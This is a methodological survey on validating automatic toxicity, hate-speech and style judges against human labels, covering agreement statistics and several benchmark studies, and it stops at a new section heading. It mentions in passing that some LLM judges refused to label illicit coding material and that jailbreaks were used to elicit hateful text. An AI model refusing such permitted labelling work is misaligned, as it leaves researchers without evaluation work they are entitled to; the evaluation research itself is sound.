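weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement)

Weighted kappa with quadratic weights counts a one-step disagreement as 1 and a two-step disagreement as 4. Suppose a rater and two judges each call 60 of 100 texts harmless, 20 borderline and 20 toxic, and each judge disagrees with the rater on 20 texts. Judge A only confuses harmless with borderline, while judge B only confuses harmless with toxic. Ordinary kappa is 0.64 for both. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 1.28 per text. Judge A's observed disagreement is 0.2 and judge B's is 0.8, so their weighted kappas are 0.84 and 0.38.

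Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, and it still works when different people label different texts:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two labels of the same text, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Like weighted kappa, alpha can count large disagreements more heavily. The 200 texts have 400 labels, 60 toxic and 340 not, so Dₑ is 2 × 60 × 340 / (400 × 399), or 0.256. Dₒ is 0.10, which makes alpha 0.61, almost the same as kappa. The two measures can differ more when one rater labels texts toxic far more often than the other, because kappa uses each rater's own rate while alpha pools them.

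A judge cannot be validated against human raters who barely agree with each other. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reached this conclusion after human readers rated how far scientific questions had since been resolved and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.17.

The LLM judges in that study mostly agreed with each other more than the people did, with kappas of up to 0.71, so agreement between judges cannot replace agreement between people. The remedy for low agreement between people is to rewrite the definition and label a new sample.

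### How many texts to label

The judge in the 200-text example caught 20 of 30 toxic texts, a sensitivity of 0.67. Because 30 texts is a small number, the true figure could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n texts, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The judge's sensitivity, 20 out of 30, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.81, so the judge might miss half of all toxic texts or only a fifth of them. Its specificity, 160 out of 170, is known much more precisely, with an interval from 0.90 to 0.97.

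Only toxic texts help to measure sensitivity, so the sample has to contain enough of them. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.67 with an interval of about ±0.10 takes roughly 85 toxic texts, and ±0.05 takes roughly 340. If 15% of outputs are toxic, people would have to label about 570 or 2,300 random texts to find that many. Sampling more of the high-scoring texts reduces the labelling, but by less than it seems to, because toxic texts with low scores are still hard to find.

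Researchers usually get an interval for kappa or alpha by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled texts, with repeats allowed, recompute the measure, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *ProactBench* (2026) used 10,000 such samples and reported an alpha of 0.69 between its human raters, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.76. The kappa of 0.61 in the example has an interval of about 0.45 to 0.76.

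### A worked case: harmful coding answers

In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested a judge built on frozen embeddings against human labels of generated text. They wrote 509 prompts asking for help with harmful programming tasks, on subjects such as ransomware, phishing and copy protection. They then collected responses from 70 language models and sampled 1,000 responses, balanced across models and subjects.

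Three of the researchers gave every response one of four labels, in order of increasing harm: a refusal, harmless information only, an answer with a warning, or an answer without one. They discussed the definitions and some examples beforehand, then worked independently. Weighted kappa was 0.95, 0.92 and 0.91 for the three pairs of raters, and alpha for all three was 0.95. Most disagreements arose because a rater missed a short warning in a long response, or because it was unclear how much help turned a refusal into harmless information. At least two of the three always agreed, so every response had a majority label.

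To build the judge, the researchers put each prompt in front of its response and embedded the combined text with a model from OpenAI. They then ran auto-sklearn, a program that automatically searches for a good classifier, for four minutes. They trained on half of the 1,000 responses and tested on the other half, keeping the mix of labels the same in both, and repeated this with four different splits.

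| Embedding model | Mean kappa | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.822 | 0.017 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.820 | 0.022 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.805 | 0.015 |

This is a good result for 500 training texts. The researchers also tried prompting LLMs as judges, but performance depended heavily on the model and the prompt, and some models refused to label illicit material. SetFit did worse than the frozen embeddings because the encoders that fit on the researchers' hardware accepted only 512 to 1,024 tokens, and many responses were far longer.

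Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose the best classifier from all 12 runs as the final judge. Its kappa of 0.854 is probably too high, because some test halves are easier than others and choosing the best run favours an easy one. The classifier used text-embedding-3-small, which averaged 0.820 over four splits, so the other three splits must have averaged about 0.81. The mean is a better guide to how the chosen classifier will do on new responses. It would have been safer to choose the embedding model by its mean kappa, train the final classifier on all the labelled responses, and test it once on a fresh set.

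A fresh set would also have avoided overlap between the two halves. With 1,000 responses to 509 prompts, a random split often puts responses to the same prompt in both halves, and both contain responses from the same 70 models. The kappas therefore measure agreement on new responses to familiar prompts from familiar models, yet the researchers plan to keep adding new models to their benchmark. They could have tested the judge on unfamiliar prompts and models by keeping some of each out of the training half. Even so, their check is more informative than accuracy on a public comment dataset, because the labelled texts came from the models whose output they wanted to judge.

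### Agreement between humans as a reference point

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that their classifier doesn't quite match human labellers. That may well be true, but its 0.82 isn't directly comparable with the human 0.91 to 0.95. They specify weighted kappa for the human pairs but say only "Cohen's κ" for the classifier. If the classifier's figure is unweighted, the comparison is probably unfair to it. But the human figures measure agreement between two people, while the classifier's figure measures its agreement with a majority, which makes the classifier look better. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, call this kind of comparison misleading.

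A judge can agree with the majority of human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, even if it is less accurate than each of them. Suppose three raters each label 80% of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of texts, and their majority is right on 89.6%. A judge that is right on only 75% of texts would agree with the majority on 0.75 × 0.896 + 0.25 × 0.104 = 70%, which is higher than the 68% agreement between raters. It would agree with a single rater on only 65%.

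The opposite mistake is to compare each rater with a majority that includes the rater's own vote. In this example, each rater agrees with that majority 84% of the time, but an equally good fourth rater would agree with it only 74% of the time. A fair comparison measures the judge and each human against the same people, excluding the human being tested.

Even in a fair comparison, a judge can agree with a single rater more often than raters agree with each other. The judge in the example would do so if it were right on 85% of texts, because it would then agree with a single rater on 71%. This is possible because a judge trained on many people's labels doesn't inherit any one person's lapses. Han and colleagues found that a few LLM judges agreed with individual annotators slightly better than the annotators agreed with each other (average kappa 0.801). They suggest that the judges may be more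 reliable than a single person, or may be ignoring subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree. Agreement figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

Disagreement among raters also limits how closely any judge can correlate with their ratings. If two single ratings of the same text have a correlation of r, a perfect judge's expected correlation with the average of k ratings is √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)). With r at 0.5, this limit is 0.71 for one rating and 0.87 for three. In a study of how safe streets look in photographs, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), raters disagreed so much that the limit was 0.366 for one rating and 0.780 for ten. A judge's correlation of 0.35 would be close to the limit for one rating but far below the limit for ten.

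Whether to use a majority label depends on what disagreement among raters means. Suppose 60% of people find a text toxic. A judge that flags it agrees with the majority of any large panel, but with only 60% of individual raters. Resnick and colleagues argue that if both reactions are legitimate, the judge should get 60% credit. They recommend scoring it against each rater separately and averaging the results. The same advice applies if missing an obvious insult is worse than missing a borderline one, because the average gives more weight to texts on which people agree.

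They also propose a more intuitive unit, rater equivalence, which is the number of people whose combined labels would predict another person's label as well as the classifier does. The raw scores of an early Jigsaw classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia were equivalent to about 4.2 raters. After calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, they were equivalent to about 7.6, although the margin of error was wide. The measure needs only the classifier's scores and several human labels per text, so it also works for an embedding judge.

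Researchers can use a statistical test to decide whether a judge can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced one that leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater does. This test requires the same people to label every text, a requirement that *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed. The newer test resamples the texts many times, draws three human labels for each text, and computes alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and computes alpha again.

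Alpha may fall by at most 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. If the humans have an alpha of 0.70, the mixed panel needs at least 0.67. The judge passes if alpha stays within this margin in about 95% of the resamples. In simulations with 100 texts, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the raters and rarely accepted worse ones. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because random labels can pass when it is below 0.1. They designed the test for LLM judges, but it uses only the labels. Results depended heavily on the attribute. With default prompts, every LLM judge they tried passed on restaurant ratings and none passed on the severity of hate speech.

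### Single texts and whole generators

In the 200-text example, the judge wrongly flags 10 texts and misses 10 others. These errors cancel out, so it counts 30 toxic texts, exactly as many as the humans do, although it is wrong about one text in ten. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) expresses the general rule as an identity:

total disagreement = difference in rates + 2 × the smaller one-sided disagreement

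For the example, this gives 10% = 0 + 2 × 5%. If the judge had wrongly flagged 20 texts and missed 5, the result would be 12.5% = 7.5% + 2 × 2.5%. The total matters to someone using a judge to filter individual texts, while someone comparing generators cares mainly about the rates and whether they rank the generators correctly.

A judge that makes many mistakes on single texts can still rank generators correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on every generator's output. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.94 would flag about 12% of the output of a generator that is toxic 10% of the time, and 15% for one that is toxic 15% of the time, which puts them in the right order. But if the more toxic generator writes subtler insults, and the judge catches only a third of them, it will flag about 10% of that generator's output and reverse the ranking. A good kappa for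 all the texts together could hide this error.

Researchers should count the judge's errors separately for each generator, though this takes far more labels than measuring one overall error rate. In *ProactBench*, exact agreement between the LLM judge and the human majority ranged from 57% (4 of 7 texts) to 73% (8 of 11) across five models. Each model had only 7 to 11 texts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

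To check how the judge ranks generators, a researcher can compute each generator's toxicity rate from the human labels and again from the judge's, then compare the two orders with a rank correlation. A high correlation is weak evidence when there are few generators, since a judge that ranked three of them at random would get the order right one time in six. The result also depends on which generators are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which used LLM judges on long answers to research questions, found that agreement with humans rose when the comparison covered very different systems and fell when it covered only the best ones. Similarly, a toxicity judge may distinguish a crude generator from a polite one but be no help in choosing between two polite ones.

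The human rates need to be reliable too. On a toxicity dataset, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per text for comparing systems rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for separate groups of raters labelling separate batches. Most validation studies can afford only three raters per text.

The Delft study ranks its 70 models by how often they simply answer a harmful request, and reports that larger models do so somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.27 with size). Humans labelled 1,000 responses, about 14 per model, so a rate calculated from these labels would have a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points for each model, which is too imprecise to check the ranking. If the classifier tends to miss short warnings, as the human labellers sometimes did, models that give short warnings will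 look more harmful than they are.

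## How well automatic judges have agreed with people

Fine-tuned encoder classifiers and hosted services often agree well with human raters on blatant hate speech. They do much worse on harmless text that contains swearing, politely worded requests for abusive material, and sentences between two extremes. Current LLM judges have come closer to human ratings in most direct comparisons. Few studies have compared either kind of judge with a classifier head on a frozen embedding.

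### Hate speech from six language models

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight hate speech classifiers on text from six language models, all now old. They applied six short prompts, half negative and half positive or neutral, to 34 identity groups. Each model answered every prompt three times normally and three times with each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. This produced 11,016 texts.

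Two researchers labelled each text as hateful, not hateful or, if the model had declined to answer, not applicable. A third joined in when they disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85. The researchers excluded the 3,178 refusals, which left 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful.

The eight judges were Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and six open classifiers built on BERT or RoBERTa, including two versions of Detoxify. The table gives results for six of them. The F1 is macro-averaged, meaning it is the mean of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. The last column is for posts that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

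| Judge | All generated text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | OPT | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.731 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.909 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.892 | 0.687 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.835 | 0.741 | 0.595 |
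| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.543 |

All eight judges did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.621, and its accuracy on non-hateful texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. It wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's 726 non-hateful texts, and these errors made up more than half of its flags on GPT-4's output. The published figures imply that it caught about 94% of the hateful texts from GPT-3.5 and about 98% of those from GPT-4.

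Swearing seems to be the main reason. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its non-hateful texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Some of the models' harmless texts praised a group by putting an expletive in front of "amazing". A human rater reads this as a compliment, but a classifier trained on online comments can mistake it for an insult, because such words appear mostly in insults in its training data. An embedding judge trained on the same comments could easily make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4's text was harder to read and had a more varied vocabulary.

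Part of the fall comes from the mix of texts rather than their wording. Hateful texts made up 72% of the labelled output from GPT-3.5 but only 31% of that from GPT-4, and F1 depends on this proportion. With its GPT-3.5 error rates, Perspective would have scored about 0.84 on GPT-4's mix, so the mix explains only a small part of its drop to 0.621. Difficult labels don't explain the rest, since the raters agreed almost perfectly on GPT-4's texts (alpha 0.96). On OPT's texts, where most judges also did poorly, alpha was only 0.61, so some of the judges' apparent errors there may be the raters' own.

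Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers lose accuracy on text from newer language models. They compared only one pair of models from one company, which is weak evidence for a trend. Two thirds of the runs also used a jailbreak, which may have caused much of GPT-4's swearing. The result is better evidence that swearing misleads these classifiers, whichever model produces it. TweetHate was the exception, as its score fell by only 0.016. Its training on tweets may have helped, but HSBERT was also trained on tweets and fell from 0.813 to 0.606.

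The figures also leave out refusals, which made up 43% of GPT-4's responses and 18% of GPT-3.5's. A researcher measuring a generator's toxicity would normally keep them, since they are part of its output. If Perspective had passed all 789 of GPT-4's refusals, its accuracy on GPT-4's harmless output would have been 74% instead of 46%. It might have flagged some of them, though, because a refusal can repeat the name of the group or part of the request.

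Most of the judges did better on generated text than on the human posts, but the prompts were simple and asked openly for negative statements, so the hateful answers were probably blunt. Subtler generated insults would be harder to judge.

### Requests typed into a chatbot

People rarely insult a chatbot the way they might insult somebody online, and are more likely to ask it politely for something abusive. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that users had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and found about 7% of them toxic. These are human messages rather than generated text, but they show how chat-style text affects an automatic judge.

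With a threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic messages. 91% of the messages it flagged were toxic, but its F1 for toxic messages was only 0.053. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.206.

To test whether the encoder or the training text caused the poor results, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same RoBERTa model separately on several datasets. Its F1 was 0.284 when trained on Jigsaw's comments, 0.477 when trained on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset made for testing language models, and 0.721 when trained on ToxicChat's own training half. Training on six older datasets combined gave 0.427, lower than the best of them alone. The encoder was the same each time, so the differences came from the labelled texts. A head on a frozen embedding would probably also benefit from training on texts like those it will judge, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

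Perspective's scores were more useful than its toxic-or-not classifications. In a trial, Lin and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.037 missed only one of 48 toxic messages. They used it to set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, which cut their labelling by about 60%. Toxic messages therefore tended to score higher than most harmless ones, but nearly all the toxic messages scored far below 0.7.

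### Detoxified sentences in nine languages

Detoxification means rewriting a toxic sentence to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) studied the output of 20 detoxification systems in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The test used 100 toxic sentences per language and produced 16,600 pairs of an original and its rewrite. Native speakers chose the more toxic text in each pair, or neither.

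The usual automatic score is the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, as estimated by a classifier fine-tuned from XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. If the classifier reacts to the topic of a sentence, the score stays low however politely the rewrite is worded.

Protasov and colleagues kept the same classifier but ran it on three texts: the toxic original, the system's rewrite and a polite version written by a person. Their score follows two fixed rules:

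- If the rewrite looks more toxic to the classifier than the original, the score is 0.
- If the rewrite looks at least as non-toxic as the human version, the score is 1.

In between, the score is meant to reflect how far the rewrite has moved from the original towards the human version. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 0.05 probability of being non-toxic, the human version 0.60 and the rewrite 0.62 (invented figures). The plain score is only 0.62. The three-text score is 1, because the human version shows that this classifier gives a polite sentence on the subject about 0.60. The comparison cancels out a bias that affects the rewrite and the human version equally.

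The three-text score correlated better with the human comparisons than the plain score did in every language except English, where it was slightly worse. But prompted LLM judges usually did better than either. The three-text score beat all six of them only in Chinese, and its correlations in the other languages were poor. GPT-4.1-mini did well in all nine languages. A fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest correlation of any judge in Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian.

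The LLM judges had an advantage because they received both texts and the same question as the human raters, while the classifier had to score each text separately. The fine-tuned Llama had a further advantage because all the systems had rewritten the same toxic sentences. The researchers trained it on the output of 14 systems and tested it on the other six, so its training data probably included the original test sentences, along with human verdicts on similar rewrites. Its results may not hold for new sentences.

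A second test in Russian, with 875 toxic sentences and 15 systems, gave the opposite result. The researchers' classifier-based score agreed with people better than both of the LLM judges they tried. Protasov and colleagues call this surprising, since nearly all the LLM judges had beaten their score on the first Russian dataset. The choice of dataset could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about which judge to use for Russian.

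An embedding judge could also use the three-text score, which needs only a probability from the classifier. The score also needs a human-written version of the text, which is harder to supply. A detoxification benchmark has one for every sentence, but a free continuation of a prompt has no single correct answer to compare it with.

### Formality and the middle of the scale

Many classifiers learn from two opposite groups of texts, such as formal and informal sentences, and then have to score texts that belong to neither. In *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021), Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues examined this problem in systems that make informal sentences formal. Those systems are long out of date, but the problem isn't specific to them.

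The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R on 105,000 English examples to classify sentences as formal or informal. On sentences written by people, it had an F1 of 0.90 in English and Brazilian Portuguese, 0.89 in Italian and 0.86 in French. They then applied it to the systems' output, which people had rated on a seven-point scale from very informal to very formal. The classifier did well at the two ends of the scale and worse towards the middle, where most of the output was. In Brazilian Portuguese, Italian and French, it also labelled too many sentences as formal.

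Earlier researchers had apparently trusted automatic judges too much because the judges were accurate on sentences written by people. Briakou and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on formality and found that, where a comparison was possible, the system with the best automatic score differed from the one human raters judged best 59% of the time. This figure is based on few comparisons, because many of the papers had no human ratings of style.

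Briakou and colleagues remedied this by fine-tuning the same encoder to predict formality ratings instead of two categories, using only about 5,000 rated English sentences. The rank correlation between its predictions and people's ratings of the systems' output was 0.67 in English, 0.72 in Portuguese, 0.61 in Italian and 0.59 in French. A developer with graded labels can train a head on a frozen embedding the same way, using linear instead of logistic regression.

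The choice of encoder mattered more outside English. Multilingual BERT, an older encoder, was almost level with XLM-R in English (0.66) but eight to ten points behind in the other languages. Translating the output into English before scoring it lowered the correlation, in French from 0.59 to 0.37. Machine translation tends to make text more formal, which changes the attribute the judge is supposed to measure.

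Even the graded model was weak at ranking whole systems. It picked the system that people ranked higher in 25 of 40 comparisons, where guessing would average 20. However, the test put a formality judge at a disadvantage, because people also considered meaning and fluency when ranking the systems.

### Sentiment, style and what similarity misses

*Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared two ways of measuring how strongly a rewrite had changed the sentiment or other style it was meant to change. The first asked Llama 3 70B for a rating. The second used the token probabilities of a smaller Llama model, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and needed no labelled examples.

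The second method gives the small model the original sentence with three different instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token i of the finished rewrite, it records the probability under each instruction. The score is the average difference over the n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ [p_style(i) − max(p_paraphrase(i), p_repeat(i))]

If a system changes "The service was slow" to "The service was wonderful", the first three words contribute little to the score because they are likely under all three instructions. "Wonderful" raises the score because it is much more likely after an instruction to make the sentence positive than after an instruction to paraphrase it.

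The table shows each method's correlation with human ratings of style strength. The last row covers a new test set that mixes six tasks, including sentiment, politeness and detoxification.

| Human ratings | Llama 3 70B, prompted | Token probabilities, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Formality | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Appropriateness of arguments | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Simplicity, first set | 0.59 | 0.02 |
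| Simplicity, second set | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| New mixed test set | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The prompted model was better overall, but the much smaller one did better on sentiment. None of these correlations is high, and either method would make many mistakes on single sentences. Pauli and colleagues deliberately left out classifiers trained for one style, so the table doesn't show whether an LLM judge would beat a sentiment classifier. They note that trained classifiers, often based on RoBERTa, were still standard in research on style.

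Researchers often check that a rewrite has kept the original's content by computing the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings. In the study's clearest result, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of content on the output of real systems, close to Llama 3's 0.64.

Pauli and colleagues suspected that the existing data was too easy because the good rewrites in it stayed close to the original wording. They built 500 new examples to separate a rewrite's quality from its similarity in wording. Every original got one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the wording but contained a factual error. In one example, the Chinese president's lunch with the Brazilian president becomes a grand meeting that strengthens ties in the first rewrite and an enjoyable lunch with the Brazilian first lady in the second.

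On this set, the correlation for cosine similarity dropped to 0.01, while Llama 3's rose to 0.82. For the sentiment examples, cosine similarity had a correlation of −0.50, so it tended to score the rewrite with the error higher. Every change to the text lowers the similarity score, including the change of style the system was supposed to make.

Protasov and colleagues got a much better result from embeddings on their detoxified sentences. Their score was a weighted average of the rewrite's similarity to the original (40%) and its similarity to a human version (60%). It agreed with people better than all the prompted LLM judges did in six of the nine languages. The two findings are compatible if most of those rewrites changed only a few words. They show how a score can look valid on ordinary output and fail when the output changes in a way the old data didn't include, though neither is a test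 of a classifier head.

### Current LLM judges on generated sentences

In the most recent large comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) evaluated ten LLM judges from 2025 and 2026 alongside older tools. They used the language model Grok 4.1 to write sentences with varying sentiment and toxicity. People rated 501 of the sentences for sentiment (ten raters each) and 521 for toxicity (15 raters each) on a scale from 1 to 7. Alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity.

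The researchers tried every LLM judge with three prompts and four rating scales, which made 120 versions for each attribute. The table gives the average distance from the mean human rating and the size of the overall bias, regardless of direction. The LLM figures are averages over all 120 versions.

| Attribute | Judge | Average error (points) | Size of bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | LLM judges | 0.61 | 0.16 |
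| Toxicity | Perspective | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | Detoxify | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLM judges | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | VADER | 1.18 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | TextBlob | 1.46 | 0.02 |

The LLM judges were clearly closer to people on both attributes. For toxicity, this was true even with the shortest prompt, which contained no examples and gave an average error of 0.68.

The comparison makes Perspective and Detoxify look worse than it should. Both estimate how likely people are to call a text toxic, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted that probability linearly to a scale from 1 to 7. Raters might give a mildly dismissive sentence a 3, though perhaps only one person in 20 would call it toxic if forced to say yes or no. A perfect estimate of that probability, 0.05, would become 1.3 on the seven-point scale, an error of 1.7 points. Consistent with this, both classifiers rated the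 sentences as less toxic than people did, and this bias accounts for most of Perspective's error.

A developer could correct much of this by fitting a curve from classifier scores to human ratings on a small labelled sample. The curve wouldn't fix cases where the classifier ranks sentences in the wrong order, so the corrected classifiers might still do worse. An embedding judge can avoid the problem if its head learns from graded ratings.

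The sentiment result is even weaker evidence about embedding judges, because VADER and TextBlob use word lists and rules, not a trained encoder. A modern classifier should easily beat both.

A weakness of LLM judges is that their ratings change with the set-up. Changing only the rating scale shifted the average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. The worst scale ran from −3 to 3, and judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". No model was best with every prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten with four combinations but ninth with two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the bias by about a third.

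LLM judges can also agree closely with a person on yes-or-no questions about generated text. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), an LLM judge and a human annotator separately decided whether 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two had complied with an unsafe request. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86. The study used only one annotator for this comparison, so it does not show whether two people would have agreed more or less closely than the judge and the annotator did. The study also tried a detector that searches for fixed phrases, which flagged less than 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

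Results are worse for subtle toxicity and for languages with different cultural norms. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of toxic prompts and outputs in 28 languages, including some written to test whether a judge detects culture-specific toxicity. The ten language models tested, which are no longer current, mostly had acceptable accuracy, but their agreement with human judges on overall toxicity was low. They had particular trouble with text that is harmful only in context, such as microaggressions.

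On the English part of RTP-LX, even small models' ratings agree fairly well with human ratings. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, measured a correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for Gemma 3 4B, a free model from Google. They had rejected Perspective and Detoxify because they wanted to measure how severe the toxicity was, and both tools estimate only how likely a text is to be toxic.

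### Tests of embedding heads

Direct evidence about classifier heads is scarce. The best comes from the Delft study, which found a kappa of about 0.82 with human labels, but only for harmful coding answers. El Assadi and colleagues compared frozen embeddings with LLMs, but on human-written text. None of the toxicity or sentiment comparisons described here includes all three of a classifier head on an embedding model, a fine-tuned classifier and a current LLM judge, tested against the same human ratings of generated text.

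*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a classifier, closely related to embedding-based judges, that did well on ToxicChat. It takes the internal vectors of a frozen language model, Llama-3.2-3B, as input instead of an embedding. It learns how much weight to give each token and layer, then classifies the result.

The head trained on the frozen model had an F1 of 0.845 on messages labelled by people. T5, a language model fine-tuned on the same dataset, reached 0.822, and a simpler method that uses the frozen model's next-token probabilities reached 0.778. So freezing the main network doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least when the training texts resemble the test texts. Most embedding judges use logistic regression on a single embedding, which might do worse because it is simpler than this head, and the study found that learned weights worked better than fixed ways of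 using the vectors. The labelled messages were also written by users rather than generated by a model.

*HoloAegis* (2026), by contrast, does almost no training. It embeds collections of example texts with a frozen encoder, groups the embeddings into clusters, and judges a new text by where its embedding lies relative to the clusters. On toxicity, its performance was not significantly different from that of a safety classifier built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. It was 20 points better at recognising harmful behaviour, measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

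But it was 36 points worse on over-safety, which means recognising harmless texts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. That question's embedding may lie close to those of violent requests because they share vocabulary. HateBench's fine-tuned classifiers had similar trouble with friendly swearing.

Larger models can also struggle to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones that sound dangerous. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier built on a language model, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless ones were ordinary, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded dangerous. WildGuard, a similar classifier, caught at least 97.5% in every condition. Test sets for any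 kind of judge should include harmless texts that look harmful.

### Cost, speed and the best case for each judge

A small LLM judge is now cheap for a study that only scores finished texts. Joh and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B to score about 4.65 million social media posts for $20.52, or roughly $4.40 per million. At that rate, scoring the 600,000 trial sentences in the DATG experiment would cost less than $3. GPT-4.1-nano cost nearly ten times as much, and the largest models far more.

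A slow judge is a bigger obstacle when it guides the generator, because generation has to pause for each score. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports timings on one graphics card. Safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per text. Two probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors, took 16 and 26 milliseconds on their own. One of them added only 4 milliseconds when the language model was already processing the text for another purpose.

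Scoring DATG's 600,000 sentences one at a time would take between 8 and 15 hours with the large classifiers, a little over 4 hours with the slower probe, and 40 minutes with the probe that shares the model's computation. Scoring many texts at once would shorten all of these times. The figures also vary with hardware, and *HoloAegis* reports that LLM-based safety classifiers take more than 180 milliseconds and use at least 14 gigabytes of graphics memory.

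A frozen embedding with a trained head is most useful when there is a large volume of text, several attributes to score, and a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples from the generators under study. The Delft result suggests that 500 labelled responses can be enough. The head will agree least with people where the wording of a text is misleading, as with friendly swearing.

A fine-tuned encoder classifier makes most sense when the frozen embedding has proved too weak and there are many labels of the right kind. Training on such labels raised RoBERTa's score on ToxicChat from 0.284 to 0.721. An existing classifier is convenient for blatant hate speech, where TweetHate reached an F1 of 0.949 on Vicuna's output without new training. Hosted classifiers have the advantage that many older papers report their scores, but Perspective's closure removes the most widely used one.

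LLM judges are the best choice when labels are scarce, the attribute's definition is unusual, or the study needs degrees of severity. They also did well in most of the languages Protasov and colleagues tested. A researcher should fix the model, prompt and rating scale in advance and use the same ones for every generator.

LLM judges and embedding judges can be combined. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses LLM judges' verdicts to train smaller encoder judges, then tests the encoders on separate ground-truth labels. A developer could do the same with an embedding judge by having an LLM label several thousand of the generator's outputs and training a head on them. The head would also learn the LLM's mistakes. If the LLM overlooks microaggressions, the head will tend to overlook them too, and a test set labelled by the same LLM would count those misses as correct. People therefore have to label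 the test set.

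## Turning scores into a claim about a generator

To make a claim such as "this method halves toxicity", a researcher reduces thousands of scores to one number per generator. The claim can be wrong even if the judge agrees fairly well with people. The researcher may misread what a score means, choose a summary that hides the toxic texts, overlook mistakes that the judge makes more often on one generator's texts than on another's, or compare scores from two versions of the judge.

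### What a score of 0.7 means

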